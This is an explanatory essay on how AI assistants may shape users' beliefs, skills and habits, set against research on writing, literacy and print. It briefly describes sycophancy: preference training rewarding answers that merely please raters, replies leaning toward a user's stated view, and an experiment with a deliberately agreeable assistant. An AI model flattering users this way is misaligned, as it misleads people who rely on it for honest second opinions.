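# How Conversational AI Assistants May Change the Way People Reason and Form Beliefs

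## What would it mean for an AI assistant to change how someone reasons?

A conversational assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that converses with users in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best known. People now ask these programs questions they would once have taken to a book, a search engine, a doctor or a friend. Psychologists, philosophers and economists have begun to study how this affects users. Much of their vocabulary comes from older arguments about how writing, calculators and computers affected the mind.

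Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue a document but converses poorly, so they train it further. In preference training, people (or other models used in their place) compare answers to the same question and pick the one they like better, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those picked. This affects how long the answers are, how sure they sound and how readily the assistant agrees with the user. Raters can reward only what they notice, so an answer that merely pleases them may score as well as a correct one. Many assistants can also search the web and keep notes from earlier conversations, so two people who type the same question may get different replies.

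### How many people use assistants, and for what

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) found that about half of adults in the United States use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. The size of the rise is approximate because the 2024 question was worded differently and went only to people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. Searching for information is the most common purpose. In the same survey, 42% said they use chatbots for it, compared with 38% for work tasks and 20% for medical advice (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). Pew Research Center (2026) also found that 13% of adults get news from chatbots and one in ten look to them for emotional support. Fewer adults, 8%, say they ask chatbots for information about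 the 2026 election (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

Counting messages instead of people gives a somewhat different picture. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined OpenAI's files, which sort a million consumer messages a month by topic. In September 2026 the largest topic was practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. It made up 28.1% of messages, and writing made up 21.4%. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reported that looking things up accounts for about one message in five. Work-related messages fell from 51.6% of the total in July 2024 to 32.2%. A language model does the sorting. The files leave out business accounts, so they understate use at work. Still, in about half of these messages people ask what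 to do, how to do it or what is true, and those are the exchanges in which an assistant could plausibly affect how they think.

### A belief, a skill and a habit

"Changing how someone reasons" can mean at least three things, which people often conflate in public arguments about AI. The example of a medical decision makes the differences fairly clear.

Suppose a 60-year-old man has a 12 in 100 chance of a heart attack over the next ten years. His doctor offers him a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and says it would cut his risk by a quarter. He doubts that the drug is worth the trouble. He then asks an AI assistant, reads that the drug would prevent about three heart attacks among 100 people like him, and decides that it is worth taking. His belief about the statin has changed, but if another doctor tells him next month that a different drug cuts a different risk by a third, he still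 won't know how to work out what that means for him, and he will still call his pharmacist first, as he always has.

Now suppose that he meant to take the statin all along, and the assistant teaches him to do the arithmetic himself. A quarter of 12 is 3, so the risk falls from 12 in 100 to 9 in 100. He has gained a skill, but his view of the drug and his loyalty to the pharmacist are the same. People can also lose skills. A nurse who used to do such sums every day and now hands them to an assistant may be slow at them a year later. Her loss starts with a change of habit, as losses of skill usually do, because skills fade when people stop using them.

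A habit, in this sense, is what a person does by default when a question arises. The man might stop reading the leaflet and ringing the pharmacist, and instead type every question into his phone. If the replies match what the pharmacist would have told him, he ends up with the same beliefs. He can still do the sum as well as ever without the phone. But his habit has changed, because he consults a different source and may no longer try to work out an answer before he asks.

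Strictly speaking, only the skill and the habit concern *how* he reasons, while the belief concerns what he reasons from. So an experiment in which an assistant shifts people's views on a policy does not show that they reason any worse, and they may have learned something true. An experiment in which students do badly on an exam after weeks of help measures a skill, not their opinions. Habits are the hardest of the three to observe, because a researcher has to watch what people do when nobody has set them a task. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. That looks like a habit forming, but the figures do not show what the new messages replaced, which might be a search engine, a colleague, a few minutes of thought or nothing at all.

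### Offloading, and what a tool leaves behind

*Cognitive offloading* is psychologists' term for using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) gives the examples of tilting your head to read a sideways page and saving passwords on a computer so you don't have to remember them. Most offloading is harmless, and much of it frees attention for something better. But when reliance becomes habitual, the ability to do the task may weaken until the person cannot manage without the tool. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens and which abilities it affects.

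People can also use each other as an outside store. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term *transactive memory* for a division of memory in which a person remembers who or what holds a piece of information instead of the information itself. In a marriage, one partner may know when the insurance is due and the other which cousin is allergic to nuts, and each knows to ask the other. This lets a couple or a team know more than any one member does. It depends on each person knowing who is good on which subjects, which people learn slowly, partly by finding out who was wrong. An assistant that answers questions on any subject could quickly become the source a person relies on for many of them. However much it can store, its user may or may not learn where it is weak.

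To judge any of these arrangements, one has to decide when to measure. In *Partners in Cognition*, an article on computers in education, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguish between effects *with* a tool, which are changes in what people can do while using it, and effects *of* a tool, which are changes that remain when they put it away. If a student hands in a much better essay because she used an assistant, that is an effect with the tool. Her unaided performance in an exam the following week shows the effect of the tool. The two effects can go in opposite directions. An assistant might improve her essays but reduce her ability to write one herself, or leave today's essay no better but teach her a good deal. Salomon and his colleagues expected a technology to improve performance most when the person using it is consciously engaged in the partnership, which suggests that the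 same program could have different lasting effects on two people who use it differently.

The effects *of* a tool, meaning the changes that remain when a person works without it, matter more when the tool may be unavailable. Few people mind that they cannot start a fire without matches. But it matters if a doctor can no longer read a scan when the system is down. It also matters if a voter cannot judge an argument without a program, because he then cannot check the program either.

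### Belief offloading and ordinary trust

A phone number in a contacts list is only information. A belief does more, since its owner draws conclusions from it and acts on it. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt therefore propose a special term, *belief offloading*, for relying on an outside source to form, keep or revise a belief. They set three conditions:

1. **Dependence.** The person holds the belief at least partly because of what the assistant's answer contained or how it framed the matter.
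2. **Action.** The person goes on to reason from the belief or act on it.
3. **Persistence.** The belief stays in line with the original answer later on and in other settings.

The man with the statin would meet all three conditions if he came to think the drug worthwhile because of the assistant's reply, began taking it, and a year later recommended statins to his brother on the same grounds. Guingrich and colleagues require all three in their formal definition, but they later allow that the first two may be enough and that persistence marks the point at which the belief has settled in. The looser reading seems better, because a person can act once on a belief taken from an assistant, sometimes irreversibly, and then forget it.

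People can meet the dependence condition without noticing. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks an assistant for help wording a message to a romantic partner about the partner's behaviour. The assistant supplies the wording and adds that the behaviour was inconsiderate. The user comes away with that judgment as well as a draft, and may start an argument because of it and see later incidents the same way. Such a user could sincerely report having reached the conclusion alone. Asking people where their beliefs came from is therefore a weak test of dependence. A better test is to compare people who consulted an assistant with similar people who did not.

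Belief offloading is less alarming given how much ordinary belief fits the same description. A patient who believes her doctor, takes the pills and keeps taking them meets all three conditions. Philosophers call it *testimony* when someone comes to believe a thing because another person said so, and nearly everyone relies on it for their knowledge of their own date of birth, distant countries and chemistry. Neither David Hume nor Thomas Reid thought we could do without testimony, but Hume thought we are entitled to believe others only because experience has shown them to be reliable, while Reid thought trust is a reasonable starting point that particular experiences may then correct.

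Guingrich and colleagues argue that a human witness passes on a belief held elsewhere, whereas an assistant generates or frames a claim that the user would not have produced independently. This does not separate assistants from people, because a doctor who weighs up an unusual set of symptoms also forms a judgement that did not exist before the appointment and that the patient could never have reached. The doctor believes what she says and the assistant may believe nothing, but this difference does not help much either, because people properly rely on thermometers and railway timetables, which have no beliefs.

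The better reasons for treating assistants separately are practical, and they are matters of degree. A doctor can lose her licence, and her patient has some idea of her training. A friend who exaggerates gets a reputation for it, but an assistant can write as fluently on a subject where it is unreliable as on one where it is sound. A reply may also lean towards a view the user revealed in the question, and the user then mistakes it for a second opinion. Scale matters too, as Guingrich and colleagues point out, because millions of people put their questions to a handful of models. One widely used model's mistakes don't cancel out as those of a thousand doctors partly do.

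If that is right, belief offloading is a form of dependence that may be well or badly placed, not a fault in itself. The paper contrasts it with *delegation*, in which a person hands over the research but keeps the decision ("research this; I'll decide"). That is sensible advice, but the two are harder to separate than they look, because whoever collects the arguments for and against a policy influences the decision by choosing which ones to include.

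### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys and usage records show how many people use assistants, who they are and what they ask about, but they are poor evidence of how assistants affect reasoning. If heavy users turn out to reason worse than light users, the assistants may be the cause, or people who dislike mental effort may use them most. User satisfaction is equally poor evidence. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who ask chatbots about health find the information helpful, but people can find a wrong answer very helpful until acting on it causes problems.

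Randomised experiments can test whether an assistant causes people to decide differently. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,500 participants ten decisions from a set of thirty, which included how to invest, how much money to share with a stranger and how to revise an estimate given new information. Participants first recorded which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide with no help, after a chat with an ordinary assistant, or after a chat with one instructed to be more agreeable. Because assignment was random, any difference between the groups' average choices that is larger than chance would produce must come from the chats.

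The results of such studies usually come as *effect sizes* in standard deviations. The standard deviation of a set of scores is, roughly, how far a typical score lies from the average, and the effect size, also reported as Cohen's d, is

d = (average with the assistant − average without it) ÷ standard deviation.

If exam marks typically lie 10 points from the average and the group with the assistant scores 2 points higher, d is 0.2. Dividing 2 by 10 removes the original units, which is how Conlon and Schwardmann could pool sums of money with percentages. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On the tasks that had a correct answer, the ordinary assistant improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. If scores follow the usual bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the unaided group to a score higher than about 55% of that group. One person would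 hardly notice the shift, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of users if it lasts and holds outside the experiment.

Short experiments cannot establish that an effect lasts. According to an article from the Rotman School of Management, writers took earlier findings about digital technology and the mind as signs of permanent decline, when the studies had demonstrated only temporary effects. A person who does not memorise something because a computer has saved it may have a good memory and be using it sensibly. To find a lasting effect of a tool, researchers have to let people use it for weeks and then test them without it, preferably more than once. Such studies are expensive, and participants drop out. Members of the comparison group, who are supposed to manage without an assistant, also have one on their phones. If they use it, the measured difference will tend to be smaller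 than the true one.

Even a study of several months is too short to detect changes that take a generation, such as what schools stop teaching once everyone has an assistant, or which skills children never learn because no adult around them uses them. The only evidence on that scale comes from earlier technologies. Historians can follow a society for centuries after it takes up writing or print, but they cannot randomly assign half of a population to become literate. New media also tend to arrive along with schools, trade, bureaucracies and religious movements, any of which might have changed how people thought. Historical parallels can help researchers decide where to look for an effect, and they can count against a sweeping claim if people once made the same claim about books and were wrong, but they cannot be used to estimate how large the effect of AI assistants is.

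## Did writing weaken memory or create logical thought?

People have claimed both that writing weakened memory and that it created logical thought, and psychologists have since tested parts of both claims. The older claim, about memory, appears in a passage of Plato's dialogue the *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, that people now often quote in arguments about AI. Socrates describes an Egyptian god, Theuth, who has invented letters and promises King Thamus that they will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that an inventor is a poor judge of his own invention, and that letters will do the reverse. He calls them an elixir "not of memory, but of reminding", and says that people who rely on them will stop exercising their memories and grow forgetful.

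Thamus also complains that readers will seem wiser than they are. They will read a great deal without a teacher, believe they know many things, and be tiresome company because they are mostly ignorant. Psychologists would now call this overconfidence poor calibration, a mismatch between how confident people are and how often they are right.

Socrates then adds two complaints of his own. A written text is like a painted figure, which looks alive but stays silent when questioned, so a puzzled reader can only read the same words again. A text also reaches everyone alike, including people who have no use for it or will misread it, and its author is not there to defend it. A teacher in conversation can choose a pupil and fit the explanation to him, as a sensible farmer sows seed in ground that suits it. Socrates accepts that a man may write things down as reminders for his old age, but he thinks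 written words help only someone who already knows the subject.

Of Plato's complaints about writing, only the one about forgetfulness concerns memory. A student could know a book by heart and still misunderstand it, have nobody to ask about it, or be the wrong person to read it. We therefore can't use memory tests to judge his other complaints.

Plato was not simply an enemy of books. Goody and Watt (1963) point out in *The Consequences of Literacy* that most of his dialogues argue with other philosophers, and that it is hard to see how anyone could have composed or followed an argument as long as the *Republic*'s without writing. They suspect that writing made that kind of argument possible.

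### The claim that writing made logic possible

Several scholars took up this idea in the 1960s and 1970s and proposed different mechanisms. *How Literacy Acquisition Affects the Illiterate Mind* (Huettig and Mishra, 2014), a review of experiments with people who cannot read, describes the classicist Eric Havelock's argument that literacy led to explicit definitions and logical analysis. Havelock thought that the early Greeks had to keep their knowledge in verse because verse is easy to remember. Once they had an alphabet, he thought, they could write their knowledge down and examine it instead of reciting it.

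Jack Goody, an anthropologist, and Ian Watt, a literary historian, gave the most detailed mechanism. They argued that people in a society without writing adjust their account of the past to suit the present, and nobody notices because there is no record to check it against. British officials in Nigeria wrote down the genealogies that Tiv people used to settle disputes in court. Forty years later the Tiv insisted that the written lists were wrong. Families had moved, split and died out, and the spoken genealogies had changed to match. In Ghana around 1900, the Gonja said that the founder of their state had seven sons, one for each of its divisions. Sixty years later two of the divisions had disappeared, and the Gonja said that he had five sons.

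Written records ended this quiet editing. Once the poems of Homer and Hesiod were written down, Greek readers could compare passages with each other and with current beliefs, and see where they disagreed. Around 500 BC the historian Hecataeus called the stories of the Greeks many and ridiculous, and offered his own version. Others looked for general methods of separating truth from opinion, and in Goody and Watt's view this search led to the rules of reasoning that Plato and Aristotle set out. Aristotle used letters of the alphabet to stand for the terms of an argument. Goody and Watt called their account tentative. They doubted that anyone could establish whether the alphabet caused these changes or was only a necessary condition for them, and they rejected the idea that people without writing have a different kind of mind.

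The psychologist David Olson focused on how writing affects individual readers. According to *Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978), he held that literate people learn to find the meaning of a sentence in its words alone, and can then work out what follows from a statement without asking whether it is true. He thought the alphabet, and later the printing press, had encouraged this by making language more explicit.

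In *Some psychodynamics of orality* (Ong, 1982), the literary scholar Walter Ong likens a syllogism to a text because it is fixed and self-contained. The person solving it must use only the information it contains, whereas a riddle invites people to use everything they know. His main evidence came from interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria held in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in 1931 and 1932. Luria told villagers that all bears in the snowy Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears are there. One man answered that he had only ever seen a black bear, and that each place has its own animals. The chairman of a collective farm, who could barely read, said, "To go by your words, they should all be white." Ong concluded that even a little literacy makes a large difference.

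### Why the early tests could not settle it

Even if logic did begin among people who wrote, it may not depend on writing now. *Unpackaging literacy* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) points out that a way of thinking can begin in writing and later be taught by word of mouth. A history of Greece therefore cannot show how learning to read affects an individual, so researchers have to compare readers with non-readers to find out.

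Patricia Greenfield tried this with Wolof children in Senegal, some of whom went to school. She asked them to sort pictures or objects that they could group by colour, shape or use. The schoolchildren switched more often from one basis to another and easily explained why they thought things were alike, which the other children found difficult. Greenfield took this as evidence of a general capacity for abstract thought, and suggested that written language develops it because a writer has to make sense to someone who cannot see what the writer sees. But besides learning to read, the schoolchildren had spent their days answering a teacher's questions and explaining their answers, which is close to what Greenfield's task required.

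Luria's interviews have the same weakness, since his more literate participants had also worked on collective farms or trained as teachers. The villagers' answers also do not show that they were unable to reason. Huettig and Mishra report that Scribner and Cole later gave people in Liberia a syllogism with the premise that all houses in the country are made of iron. Many who could not read rejected the syllogism because they knew the premise was false. They did much better when the problem was about blue stones on the moon, a subject on which they had no fixed opinion. So they could draw conclusions but were reluctant to follow a convention that schools teach, which is to accept a false premise for the sake of argument.

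### Reading without school: the Vai

To separate the effects of reading from those of schooling, Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole needed people who could read but had never been to school. They found such people among the Vai, on the north-west coast of Liberia. About 150 years earlier, the Vai had invented a script whose characters stand for syllables. Between 20 and 25 per cent of Vai men could read and write it. They learned it from one another, without schools or professional teachers, and did not have to master a body of book learning along with it. In most other respects the Vai lived like their neighbours.

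Scribner and Cole first gave more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and verbal reasoning tasks like those behind Greenfield's and Olson's claims. People with more years of formal schooling did better, as in earlier research. There was no significant difference on any measure between people who read the Vai script and people who could not read.

Next they tested a narrower idea, that learning to read teaches people to think about language itself. They asked participants to define words, reason from a syllogism and explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. The Vai readers did slightly better on some of these tasks, such as explaining the grammatical mistake, but not across the whole set. A person's score on one task barely predicted their score on another, which is hard to reconcile with a single underlying awareness of language.

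After a year, Scribner and Cole changed their method and watched how people used the script. Vai readers sent and received between one and forty letters a month, often by taxi. At funerals they wrote down who had brought which gift, because the family would later have to return it. Farmers and craftsmen kept accounts, and a few men wrote diaries or family histories. The researchers identified the skills these activities required, then designed tests that used the same skills on different material.

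The researchers based one test on letter-writing. A person who writes to someone in another town cannot point at things or see that the reader is confused, so the letter has to contain whatever the reader needs. The researchers taught people a simple board game in which two players race counters. With the board out of sight, each person explained the game to someone who did not know it, and also dictated a letter explaining it to someone far away. The men who could read and write the script gave far more of the necessary information, both face to face and in the letter. Nearly all of them also began by saying what kind of game it was, for example a race between two people that one of them wins. Vai letters open in much the same way. A farmer told the researchers that a writer must first make the reader understand that he is informing him of something, because then the reader "will give his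 attention there".

The other test was based on the difficulty of reading the Vai script. Vai writers leave no spaces between words, do not mark the tones that change a word's meaning, and differ in how they write long vowels. A reader has to say a string of syllables aloud, trying different tones and vowel lengths, and remember them until the words become recognizable. Scribner and Cole therefore played recordings of slowly spoken Vai sentences and asked people to repeat each one and answer a question about it. Readers had no advantage when the speaker paused between words, but when the pauses fell between syllables, advanced readers did better than everyone else, including people who had been reading for fewer years.

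Nobody assigned Vai men at random to learn the script, so the men who learned it may have already differed from the others. But if they had been more intelligent in general, they should also have done better at sorting and reasoning, and they did not. Selection could still explain part of the board game result, since people who explain things well may be more inclined to write letters. It is a less natural explanation for their advantage in understanding speech broken into syllables, because they had no such advantage when the speech was broken into whole words.

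### The practice account and its limits

Scribner and Cole concluded that researchers should think of literacy as a practice, meaning a regular activity with a goal, a technology and some knowledge of how to use it, such as writing letters, playing the piano or sewing trousers. People who do such an activity regularly often get better at the skills it needs, and can use those skills for closely related things. On this *practice account*, a medium changes the particular skills that its use exercises or displaces, not the mind in general. The Vai experiments give direct evidence only about the skills that people exercised, because they did not show what the script had displaced.

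The account also explains why schooling improved scores on so many tests. Pupils constantly practice treating each new problem as one example of a general type, and the same approach helps on psychologists' tests. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had argued in 1901 that practice at one task helps with another only where the two share elements, while their opponents thought education strengthens the mind as a whole. Scribner and Cole did not claim to have settled this older dispute.

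Scribner and Cole were also cautious about generalising their results. The Vai used their script for a few purposes, and each man usually for fewer still. Someone who reads textbooks, drafts contracts and writes essays applies the same skills to far more kinds of material. Scribner and Cole expected those skills to become correspondingly general, until the practice account and the theory of general improvement would predict the same results. This makes the practice account harder to refute, because it is consistent with both broad and narrow effects. But unlike the rival theory, it predicts that the effects will depend on what people do with writing, not merely on whether they can read. Scribner and Cole thought, for example, that analysing a text critically might teach analysis, but that learning it by rote probably would not.

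The Vai script may also have limited the effects. Huettig and Mishra note that it differs greatly from many modern scripts, and that a reader may recover only a rough sense of what the writer meant. They also doubt that anyone can completely separate literacy from schooling, because even a man who teaches his nephew the script must do some of what a schoolteacher does. They find no experimental evidence that the alphabet gives its users an intellectual advantage over users of other scripts.

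Goody and Olson both objected to the Vai study's approach. Goody argued in 1987 that literacy is a historical process, so researchers must examine its consequences for a whole society. Olson wrote in 1994 that comparing readers with non-readers could not capture what literacy does. On this view, schools are part of literacy, and an experiment should not try to exclude their effects.

The reply fits Goody's original mechanism fairly well. Someone who has two genealogies in writing can notice a contradiction between them without having become better at reasoning. *On 'Technologies of the Intellect'* (Levinson, 2020), a lecture in Goody's honour, gives the example of Edmond Halley, who in 1705 used astronomical records going back hundreds of years to predict the return of a comet. The comet takes about 75 years to return, so Halley could not have done this just by thinking harder. In the terms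 that Salomon and his colleagues used for computers, this is an effect *with* writing, and it would disappear without the records.

But this reply doesn't support Olson's earlier claim that literate individuals acquire a special logical ability, because a fact about societies cannot establish a claim about individuals. Levinson reports that the Vai findings tempered Goody's later work. Huettig and Mishra have some sympathy with the broader view of literacy, but they see no good alternative to comparing readers with non-readers to find out what reading does to a person.

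### What adults gain when they learn to read

Later experiments have compared readers with adults who missed school because they were poor or had to look after younger children. The largest differences Huettig and Mishra found concern the sounds of speech. José Morais and colleagues asked 30 Portuguese adults who could not read, and 30 who had learned after the age of 15, to add a single sound such as *p* to a word or take one away. When the answer was not a real word, so people could not recall it from memory, the non-readers were right 19% of the time and the late readers 72%. Chinese readers who knew no alphabet did about as badly on similar tasks as people who could not read. The skill evidently comes from practice with letters that stand for single sounds. Some elderly speakers of Serbo-Croat still did well more than forty years after taking at most a month of reading lessons.

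It is harder to tell how much reading itself contributes to skills that don't involve speech sounds. In one Portuguese study, people who could not read could repeat about four digits in order, people with four years of school about five, and people with nine years seven. Readers did better than non-readers at naming as many animals as they could, but not at naming things to buy in a supermarket. Huettig and Mishra suggest that reading accounts for the effects on speech sounds and on how people scan a scene, while formal education is the more likely cause of better scores on digits, syllogisms and abstract problems. They acknowledge that the effects of reading and education can't be neatly separated.

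Newer studies disagree about whether differences in memory come from literacy itself or from schooling. *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing*, a paper on the Tsimane' of Bolivia, cites a study that included self-taught readers and people who had been to school without learning to read. That study found that literacy itself affected working memory, which holds information while a person uses it. But *Schooling, Local Knowledge and Working Memory* reports that in three hunter-gatherer societies, memory for lists of words was more closely associated with schooling and skill at numbers than with reading. People's circumstances complicate all such comparisons. *The association between multilingualism and cognitive function* reports that older Indians who could not read scored lower on every kind of mental test, although hardly anyone in the study had been to school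 for long. It adds that people who cannot read also have fewer chances of well-paid or stimulating work.

In *The Effects of Sustained Literacy Engagement on Cognition and Sentence Processing*, Stine-Morrow, McCall and colleagues (2022) avoided that difficulty by randomly assigning 76 adults aged 60 to 79 to eight weeks of either leisure reading or puzzles. The readers improved more in verbal working memory and in memory for events. All the participants could already read, so the experiment tested the effect of reading a lot, not of becoming literate. The amount people read may be the more important variable. In *The Enhanced Literate Mind Hypothesis*, Huettig and Hulstijn (2024) propose that literate people gain both language and wider mental skills because they take in so much written language over the years. If they are right, these gains are broader than those of the Vai, who had much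 less to read, roughly as Scribner and Cole expected.

Scans also show physical differences in the brains of people who read. Levinson describes denser connections between the two halves of the brain and an area that comes to specialise in written characters. He thinks this supports Goody's idea that writing alters mental life. But several of the scanning studies were very small, and one of the best known included only ten people who could not read. Levinson also mentions similar changes in people who practise with an abacus, so we would expect differences in the brain under the practice account too.

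### Memory in societies without writing

Thamus predicted that people who rely on writing would remember less. However, people who do not use writing do no better on standard memory tests than people who do, and they do worse on some, such as repeating digits. These tests favour people who have been to school, but Scribner and Cole also asked 80 Vai participants to recall folk stories, a more familiar task. Adults who could not read did no better or worse than adults who could. In some later tests, people who had spent years memorising the Qur'an recalled more than readers of the Vai script, though Huettig and Mishra call the effect surprisingly small.

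Some people in societies without writing can recite for hours. Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers of epic poems in Yugoslavia, most of whom could not read, and found that they never sang a song the same way twice, although the singers insisted that they could repeat one exactly, even twenty years later. Scholars had long assumed that such performers learned their material word for word. As Ong describes it, a singer instead learned a large stock of themes and of phrases that fitted the metre, and put the story together afresh each time. Goody found something similar in Ghana, where LoDagaa people would correct a mistake in a well-known invocation of about a dozen lines, yet the same person's wording varied from one occasion to the next.

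Exact recall does occur where people train for it or where the form of the piece helps them. In 1970 the anthropologist Joel Sherzer recorded a long ritual text from a specialist among the Cuna of Panama, and nine years later the man could match the transcript sound for sound. Somali poets compose a poem privately, in a metre so strict that it allows few substitutions, and then recite it word for word. Apprentices in Japan used to spend years learning to chant *The Tale of the Heike* to music. The most famous case, the Vedic hymns, is less certain. Indian priests are said to have passed them down unchanged for some three thousand years, using drills such as reciting each pair of words forwards, backwards and forwards again. Ong doubts that they could have kept the wording fixed without a text to check it against.

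Levinson adds the example of Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea, where men and boys learn sung dramas of up to 50,000 words in ten rehearsals. Each must know all the words because he may have to sing any part alone. Most adults there can now read and write English, but they have little to read and few reasons to write, apart from church and lists of who gave what at a funeral. Literacy has not spoiled their memory for the songs, presumably because they still learn them by heart. Levinson suspects that a life full of reading erodes this kind of memory, but says he knows of no scientific work on the question.

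The clearest sign of a loss is Lord's finding that learning to read and write disabled the Yugoslav singers as oral poets. Thamus had expected memory to weaken from lack of exercise, but Lord attributed the loss to the singers' new belief that a song has one correct text, which interfered with composing as they sang.

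## How did print and broadcasting change what people trusted and believed?

Lord's Yugoslav singers stopped composing well once they believed that each song had one correct text. Printing gave readers across Europe a reason to believe something similar about books, because from about 1450 a printer could make hundreds of copies with much the same wording. Historians disagree about how far this made books trustworthy. A reader who cannot check a claim has to rely on whoever produced it or vouched for it, and people took a long time to work out who that should be. The evidence about television is more exact, because television reached some towns years before others and economists can compare people who grew up with and without it.

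### Did the press make books reliable?

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that print made texts fixed and comparable. Scribes usually added new mistakes to the old ones when they copied a book, so two scholars in different cities couldn't be sure they were reading the same words. With a printed edition, both had the same page. They could compare it with other books, find contradictions, and get errors corrected in the next edition. Goody and Watt describe Greeks doing something similar with written copies of Homer, but print involved far more readers and books.

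Eisenstein called this property typographical fixity and considered it "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning". In a passage quoted on the website A Working Library, she describes sixteenth-century scholars who reproduced the achievements of the ancient Greek world and then, remarkably soon, surpassed them. Their successors could improve a published map or chart instead of hunting for scattered fragments of one.

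Adrian Johns, a historian of science, disputed Eisenstein's thesis in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass summarises Johns as arguing that early printed books were no more fixed, reliable or standardised than manuscripts, and reports that most scholars in the field think Johns finally discredited the thesis.

According to Johns, in *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books*, early printers did not feel bound to follow an author's copy letter by letter, and their customers expected them to interpret it. An author who wanted control had to supervise the printing in person. Unauthorised printers were a worse problem. By about 1525, they were producing Martin Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of his own printers, so someone who bought a Luther Bible probably did not have one he had approved. The astronomer Tycho Brahe avoided the book trade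 by printing his observations on a press in his own castle and, as The Austin Chronicle's *The Nature of the Book* recounts, delivering them by hand to noblemen and universities.

The two historians' accounts imply different outcomes for any new medium. If the technology itself brings reliability, errors should gradually disappear as copies spread and readers compare them. If reliability depends on institutions that arrive later, the same printing technology will produce trustworthy books in one place and worthless ones in another, and the earliest readers will have the least protection.

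A famous misprint gives some support to both. In 1631 the king's official Bible printer left the word "not" out of the seventh commandment, so that it read "Thou shalt commit adultery". The printer repeated the mistake in copy after copy, where a scribe would have spoiled only one Bible. The repetition also made the mistake easy to discover, as Eisenstein would expect. The authorities cared what his Bibles said and could punish him, so they imposed a heavy fine, and the archbishop of Canterbury made him publish three texts in ancient Greek. They could not have punished a pirate whose name was not on the book.

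### Who vouched for printed books

For the first 250 years of printing, Johns says, printers supported government regulation because it gave them a stable market. In England, their guild, the Stationers' Company, kept a register of who had the right to print each title. When England stopped licensing publications in 1695, there was an outcry, and copyright law eventually replaced licensing. Copyright helped buyers identify the editions that the author or publisher had authorised, but it didn't guarantee that the contents were true.

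Natural philosophers, as scientists then called themselves, had to judge whether claims were true as well as protect their work from theft. Whiki's *Johns 1998*, a scholar's reading notes on Johns's book, describes how the Royal Society in London borrowed the guild's method, keeping a register in which a fellow could enter a discovery with his name and the date. When a new book arrived, the Society asked one or more fellows to "peruse" it and report back at a later meeting, and the others relied on their report. This was a transactive memory with formal rules, since everyone knew who had read what. Henry Oldenburg published the *Philosophical Transactions*, one of the first scientific journals. Even so, people routinely stole Robert Boyle's notes, and he was especially exposed because he recorded his experiments so carefully.

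Readers also had to learn to judge books for themselves. Whiki's *Johns 2009*, a page of notes on Johns's later history of piracy, quotes him as saying that being a good reader demanded "critical expertise". People asked who had printed a book and what sort of man its author was. Writers began to add footnotes and citations so that doubtful readers could trace a claim to its source.

A footnote helps only if someone checks it, and unchecked claims could enter even the history of printing. In 1588 a Dutch history by Adrien de Jonghe credited the invention of printing to Laurens Coster of Haarlem, on the word of an old man who said he had been Coster's servant. In the next century an English writer named Atkyns added that the king had paid to bribe a workman called Corsellis to leave Haarlem for Oxford. Atkyns wanted to show that printing in England belonged to the Crown, which would follow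 if the story were true.

His evidence was a manuscript in Lambeth Palace that nobody else had seen. Most readers could not look for it themselves, so they took his word that it existed. Whiki records that a man named Corsellis was buried in 1674 under a headstone praising his supposed ancestor, and that so many English travellers came to see Coster's house that its owner removed the inscription. Much later, Antoine Augustin Renouard examined de Jonghe's manuscript in The Hague and found the passage about Coster firmly crossed out, a deletion the printer had ignored.

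For two centuries, readers could compare printed histories, but this did not help because the histories had copied each other. Eisenstein seems right that identical copies make correction easier. But comparing sources can correct an error only if at least one of them is independent and someone is willing to look for that source.

### How print helped to spread witch trials

The mistake about Coster did little harm. A more serious case began around 1486, when a German friar and inquisitor named Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a handbook for finding, interrogating and convicting witches. Europeans had long believed in harmful magic, but the authorities had seldom prosecuted it. Earlier in the fifteenth century, before the printing press, some theologians had developed the theory that witches made pacts with the devil and were conspiring against Christian society. In the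 introduction to his translation, Christopher Mackay credits the handbook with popularising this theory and with a major role in the persecutions that followed. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

Careful readers of Heinrich Kramer's witch-hunting manual, the *Malleus Maleficarum*, had most of the assurances they could ask for. Some editions carried the approval of Cologne's theological faculty, a papal bull and an imperial decree. Later manuals all borrowed from the *Malleus*, so a magistrate who compared several of them would have found that the experts agreed. Nuremberg's council was consulting the book by 1489, and in the 1580s the authorities in Trier openly used it to justify and conduct trials.

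Researchers can use printing records to estimate how much the book contributed to witch trials. Printers in nine cities issued 28 editions by 1650, at a time when most books had only one. About a quarter of 553 larger towns and cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire held at least one recorded witch trial. The odds that a city would hold its first trial in a given year were about 30% higher when printers had issued nearly three editions in the preceding ten years, rather than the average of about one. The trials followed after a delay, which suggests that people took time to read the book and pass on its ideas. Cities with more trading partners, and cities near others that had recently held trials, were also more likely to start holding them.

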